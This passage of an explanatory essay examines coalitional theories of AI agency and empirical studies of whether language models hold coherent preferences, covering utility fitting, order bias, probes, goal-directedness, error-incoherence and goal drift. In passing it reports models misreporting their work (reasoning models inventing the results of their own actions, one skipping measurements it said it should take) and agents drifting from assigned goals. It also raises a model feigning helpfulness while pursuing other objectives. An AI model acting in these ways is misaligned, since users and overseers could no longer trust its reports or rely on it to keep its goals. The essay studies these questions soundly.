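With w = 0.6 this is 4 + 0.2a, so Alice gets every cake. With w = 0.4 it is 6 − 0.2a, so Bob gets every cake. With w = 0.5 it is always 5, so the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cakes, and the slightest incentive could decide it. Alice and Bob could toss a coin, but whoever lost would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

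Ngo thinks agents would do better to agree on a procedure that each has reason to follow honestly. For example, one agent can cut a cake and the other can choose a piece. He suggests similar procedures for the parts of a single mind, which could bet against each other in a prediction market to settle what to believe, bid for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on what to value.

Ngo also draws on *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that treats goals as predictions so rigid that the agent changes the world to fit them instead of revising them. The theory treats the logarithm of an outcome's probability as its utility. Ngo thinks it explains better than utility theory how beliefs and goals develop, but doesn't explain how goals inside one agent bargain with each other.

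### Objections to coalitional agency

The cake example persuaded few of the people who commented on it. One pointed out that Alice and Bob could both gain from a merged agent with equal weights. Suppose their oven can bake either 12 cakes to one person's taste or 8 to the other's, and they don't know in advance whose taste will be easier to satisfy. If the agent bakes only for the person who is easier to satisfy, each expects 6 cakes. If it splits the oven's time equally, one person gets 6 and the other gets 4, so each expects 5. Equal weights can also lead to an even split if extra cakes matter less the more someone has. For example, if each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, 5 cakes each gives a total of √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5, while giving one person all 10 gives √10 ≈ 3.2.

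Ngo accepted these points, but argued that such deals fail when people can lie about what they want or break their promises. Another commenter suggested that two AI systems could solve the trust problem by jointly building a successor, watching each other throughout, and giving it all their resources. Ngo answered that this works only if their code contains explicit utility functions to combine. If each system is a neural network that nobody can interpret, neither can verify the other's goals. Ngo had pointed out the same gap between behaviour and mechanism in 2021.

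One critic objected that agents don't have to be coalitions. Many chess programs search through moves and score positions with a fixed formula, with nothing like a negotiation involved. The critic also argued that when parts cooperate closely, they stop acting as separate agents. A Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of small organisms, but it hunts like a single animal. The critic expected strong optimisation to turn the parts of an AI into components of one machine in the same way.

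Ngo replied that a coalition is useful when its members understand the world in different terms. If one part of an agent devises an elaborate plan, another part may be unable to criticise it in the same terms but still recognise it as the kind of plan that usually fails. An agent that could calculate every consequence wouldn't need the second opinion. Ngo accepts that coalitions and ideal maximisers would become alike at that limit, but he thinks the limit lies far beyond what he would call superintelligence.

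He also agreed that the division into smaller agents has to stop somewhere. At the lowest level, he was willing to describe a part that picks up a cup as maximising utility over the next second, with a utility of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if it doesn't, and −10 if it knocks the cup over. This changes the objection he had made using the liver as an example. Utility may be well defined for some small mechanisms, and the harder question is whether the whole agent has a single utility function.

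Others doubted that one theory could cover every scale. The parts of an animal live or die together, so evolution favours cooperation among them much more strongly than among separate animals. Developers likewise usually train a language model as a single system, so in both cases one scale is special. Ngo himself says that coalitional agency needs much more mathematics before it is a meaningful theory, including an account of what kinds of coalition the parts would agree to form.

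*Hierarchical Agency* calls for a similar theory and requires that a group of agents itself count as an agent. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would fail, because a contract is not an agent. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tries to provide such a theory by treating agents as probability distributions and asking how several can combine into one. Statisticians usually combine probabilities either by averaging them or by multiplying them and rescaling the result.

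Suppose one part of a network gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.4. Averaging gives 0.6. With equal weights, the other method takes the square root of each product:

- yes: √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.57
- no: √(0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.35.

Rescaling the values to add up to 1 gives "yes" a probability of about 0.62. If we follow active inference and treat logarithms of probabilities as utilities, this method averages the two parts' utilities, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The whole then has the same form as its parts, as *Hierarchical Agency* requires.

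But two parts that both gave "yes" a probability of 0.62 would produce the same answer, and so would many other pairs. We therefore cannot tell from the output alone whether the network contains a disagreement. To find out, we would have to identify the network's parts and alter one to see whether the answer changes as the theory predicts.

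## What measurements of language models' preferences show

Researchers have begun to test whether more capable large language models choose more consistently, and whether anything inside a model corresponds to a utility. A model's answers about which outcomes it prefers may fit a single ranking even if it does nothing to bring those outcomes about. A model may also pursue a goal well in a short task but lose track of it in a long one. We therefore have to ask separately which choices models state, which outcomes they work towards, and how steadily they act over long tasks.

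### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked each model which outcome it preferred and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, listed the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

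They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, suppose $10,000 has a mean utility of 1.0, a car has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18. The formula gives Φ(0.6 / 0.6) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, so the model should choose the money 84% of the time. If the fitted numbers also predict choices that played no part in the fitting, then one ranking with some noise describes the model's answers well.

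The fit was better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences among three outcomes were also rarer in these models, with a probability below 1% in the largest. A model that answered at random would produce a circle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

Mazeika and colleagues also estimated each lottery's utility from a model's choices and compared it with the expected utility calculated from the lottery's outcomes. The two values were closer in more capable models, even when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, as with the result of a future election.

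This is the trend we would expect if Grace is right that there is pressure towards coherence, but the experiment doesn't show what caused it. Larger models' utilities were also more similar to one another, probably because the models learned from much of the same text, Mazeika and colleagues think. The experiment didn't offer the models a series of trades, so we don't know whether their remaining inconsistencies would lead them to accept trades that leave them worse off.

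The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisiveness as a sign of completeness, and larger models were more decisive. But an agent can be indifferent between two outcomes and still satisfy completeness, and an agent with a preferential gap still has to answer "A" or "B".

### Option order and the missing "no preference" answer

When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models use a constant "A" or "B" to express indifference. They found that averaging the answers over both orders, which turns a constant "A" into an even split, made the fitted utilities much better at predicting new choices.

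A model that answers "A" in both orders might also have a preferential gap. We could test this by changing the sum slightly. A model that is indifferent between $3,000 and the car should choose $3,100 over the car, whereas a model with a gap might still answer "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $4,000. The jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large to distinguish indifference from a gap, and the Thurstonian model would treat a gap as noise.

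Order can also affect choices that are not close to a tie. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral trade-offs each. In 36 of the 60 cases, the model's choices fitted a ranking of moral principles. But in 26 of the 30 cases about severity, presenting the same trade-offs in reverse order changed the results. In one block of questions, it almost completely reversed the ranking, which shouldn't happen if order only settled ties.

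*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. It calls a model's order bias catastrophic if the model picks the same option in both orders of presentation less than 10% of the time. A model choosing at random would do so half the time, so a score below 10% means the model chooses almost entirely by position.

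The forced-choice format may also create preferences that models would not otherwise express. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) retested this kind of result using a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The scores became more uniform across countries, but the hierarchy of countries returned when the midpoint was left out.

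One explanation is that the model does not rank nationalities and, when forced to choose, follows some weak association in its training text. Another is that it does rank them, but has learned to answer that all lives are equal whenever the answer format allows it. Changing the answer scale cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Many models choose a neutral answer when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, and the share of such answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. "Equal preference" expresses indifference, but "depends" may mean that the question leaves out something important, or that the model has no settled preference.

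Mazeika and colleagues tested other changes in presentation and found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, different option labels, typing errors and long software logs placed before the question. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences between countries shifted with the deployment context (the setting in which someone uses the model). A software log is irrelevant to preferences between countries, so stability in that test doesn't guarantee stability when the context is relevant to the question.

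### Whether newer models are more consistent

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the basic experiment on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes concerned countries, religions, animal species and policies. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that were not used to fit them, and the lowest figure for any model and topic was 88.9%.

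A stricter test gives a less impressive result. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 100 outcomes from the original list, each written in seven versions from least to most attractive. Models chose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model passed for a given outcome and alternative if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. Rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% would fail, because the fifth is lower than the fourth.

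| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason before answering helped all three, but the largest did worse than the middle one. These figures conflict less with Zhou and Ackerman's than they appear to, because each test has six steps. If each step had an independent 95% chance of going the right way, only 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of the tests would pass. The test can also be too easy, since a model that always answered "A" would choose every version exactly half the time and pass. Ajayi and colleagues therefore used further measures to check that the improvements affected the models' choices.

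Consistency also didn't rise with capability when models compared answers to questions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports circular judgments in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, although GPT-4o is the oldest of the three. These judgments were about the quality of answers, not states of the world. Larger models were clearly more consistent than smaller ones in the 2025 experiment, but the later results don't show that this trend continues among models that are already capable.

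The inconsistencies that remain may not be random. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model may alternate between several rankings, each of which is consistent. Suppose it uses one of these three rankings, with equal probability, each time it answers:

- apple, pear, quince
- pear, quince, apple
- quince, apple, pear.

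Suppose a language model is equally likely to answer from each of three rankings: apple, pear, quince; pear, quince, apple; and quince, apple, pear. It will choose an apple over a pear two thirds of the time, a pear over a quince two thirds of the time, and a quince over an apple two thirds of the time. The combined choices form a cycle, although none of the three rankings contains one.

They tested seven openly available models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. After controlling for order, wording and labels, they still found more inconsistency than a single ranking with random noise could produce. Their test assumes that the noise is the same for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' formula lets it vary. Varying noise can explain some of the inconsistency, but not cycles in which a model usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Chawla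 and colleagues found such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's answers about whom a runaway car should hit.

A mixture of rankings often predicted a model's new choices better than a single ranking did. Chawla and colleagues think this may be because models learn from millions of authors with incompatible values. But some models also needed several rankings for city populations, which have only one right order, so some of the rankings may come from patchy knowledge rather than competing values. For Gemma 4 31B, one of the largest models they tested, a single ranking was enough for everything except jokes.

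Models' estimates of other people's preferences have the same problem. If someone would pay $50 for a chair and $30 for a lamp, they should be indifferent between the chair and the lamp plus $20. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for such estimates and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them.

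### What probes for utilities establish

To look for utilities inside the models, Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes. While a model reads the description of an outcome x, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

estimated utility = w₁ × h₁(x) + w₂ × h₂(x) + … + b.

The researchers chose the probe's weights so that its output matched the utilities they had fitted to the model's choices, then tested the probe on new data. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

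A successful probe shows that the activity contains enough information to estimate the utilities by a simple sum. It does not show that the model calculates that sum or uses it to choose. Suppose some of the numbers in the activity record whether a description mentions money, and others whether it mentions death. A probe could combine them into a good estimate of utility even if no part of the network did so. A probe might work equally well on a program that only reads text and never chooses anything.

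*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) addresses both concerns. In it, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B chose which of two tasks to complete. The researchers fitted a probe on 4,000 tasks, adjusted it on 1,000 more, and tested it on another 1,000. They compared it with a baseline that used only the text of the tasks. They also shifted the model's internal activity in the direction the probe had found, to see whether its choices would change. Finally, they checked whether the probe's output changed when the model took on an evil persona.

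They concluded that the direction represents how the model evaluates tasks. Intervening on the activity gives better evidence than prediction alone because it tests whether the activity affects choices. But something can affect a choice between two tasks without being a goal. To show that the direction plays the causal role of wanting, we would also need to see the model look for another way to get the preferred outcome when the usual way is blocked. The persona test also raises the question of whether the utilities belong to the model or to the character it is playing.

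If one internal utility governed all of a model's answers, different ways of measuring it should agree. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews a study by Ren and colleagues that compared 42 models' reports about themselves with their choices between two options. The average correlation was 0.47. At that level, one measure accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other. Agreement was higher in more capable models.

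### Whether models work towards the outcomes they choose

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The two kinds of answer agree to some extent, but in both cases the models only had to say what they would choose.

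Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had chosen. They asked each model to write competition entries (essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations) and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models then judged the entries without knowing which version of the prompt had produced each one.

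| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, or merely "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, or no sponsor | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so it is consistent with no effect. The models could do better work when urged to, and the judges could tell the difference. The models also did worse work when winning would have harmful consequences, so they did not ignore what would happen if they won.

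The result shows that we cannot assume a model will pursue the outcomes ranked highest by utilities fitted to its forced choices. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices should not count as evidence that preferences affect behaviour in other settings. The models may still have preferences. Many of the low-ranked outcomes also involved saving lives, and a conscientious translator might do equally good work for either cause.

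Choices that resemble the later task may be a better guide to how a model will act. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results, and inferred from these choices how the models traded off different kinds of error, such as false alarms and missed cases. The resulting utilities described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

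### Whether models make full use of their abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully language models use the abilities they have. Shah, whose essay began the dispute about twitching robots, was one of the researchers. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

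Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm. The model could average 19 cm if it used its abilities fully, but it averages 18 cm. Its score is (18 − 15) / (19 − 15) = 0.75.

In experiments by Everitt and colleagues, language models measured blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement had a typical error of 10%, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block, but averaging 16 measurements would reduce that to 0.8 / √16 = 0.2 cm. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, which showed how well it could measure. They then gave it tasks in which measuring was only the first step.

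Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Context length did not explain the drop in performance. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests the score measures something stable about them. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The researchers also tried models trained to reason at length, but these often invented the results of their own actions.

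The score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another aim it picked up in training, such as finishing quickly. A high score also doesn't prove that the assigned goal is the model's own. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, a system with different objectives may behave helpfully because that is useful to it.

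### Systematic and random errors

If a capable model fails at a task, it may be pursuing the wrong goal consistently, or its behaviour may serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is systematic and how much varies from one attempt to the next. They define *error-incoherence* as the random share:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

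Suppose a programming task has one test, which the model's code passes in 8 out of 10 attempts. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the target is 1 and the average score is 0.8.

- The total error is the average squared distance from the target: 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.2.
- The systematic part, bias², is the squared distance of the average from the target: (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.
- The random part, variance, is what remains: 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16.

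The error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 80%. A model that failed every time would score 0%. With a single pass-or-fail test, the figure always equals the pass rate, so a model can become more "incoherent" by making fewer errors.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on Kullback–Leibler divergence.

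Errors were more random on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although its accuracy was similar. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a result of incoherence, and not only a cause of it.

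The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their systematic error fell faster than their random error. They seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably.

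Averaging several attempts divides the random part of the error by the number of attempts. In the programming example, if we could average 16 attempts, the variance would fall from 0.16 to 0.01 and the incoherence from 80% to 20% (0.01 / 0.05). An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they acknowledge that systematic error may come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. Their measure also doesn't test the axioms. If the household program repeats the same circle of trades every morning, its error-incoherence is 0%, although its preferences are circular.

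### Keeping to a goal over long tasks

An agent can also start with the right goal and gradually abandon it. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing goals, sometimes over more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure to change course. The researchers found evidence that the agents became more likely to continue patterns in the text as it grew longer.

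More recent agents resist this kind of pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents that had to maximise an imaginary hedge fund's profits mostly kept to that goal when pressed to adopt another. But when the researchers gave them a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

If a stable internal goal of making profits controlled the trading, the agent should have treated the weaker agent's trades as mistakes to correct. It may instead have been continuing the pattern in the record, or it may have taken the earlier trades as evidence of what its user now wanted, in which case it was still trying to follow instructions. We could test this by telling the agent that another system made those trades and that the user was unhappy with them.
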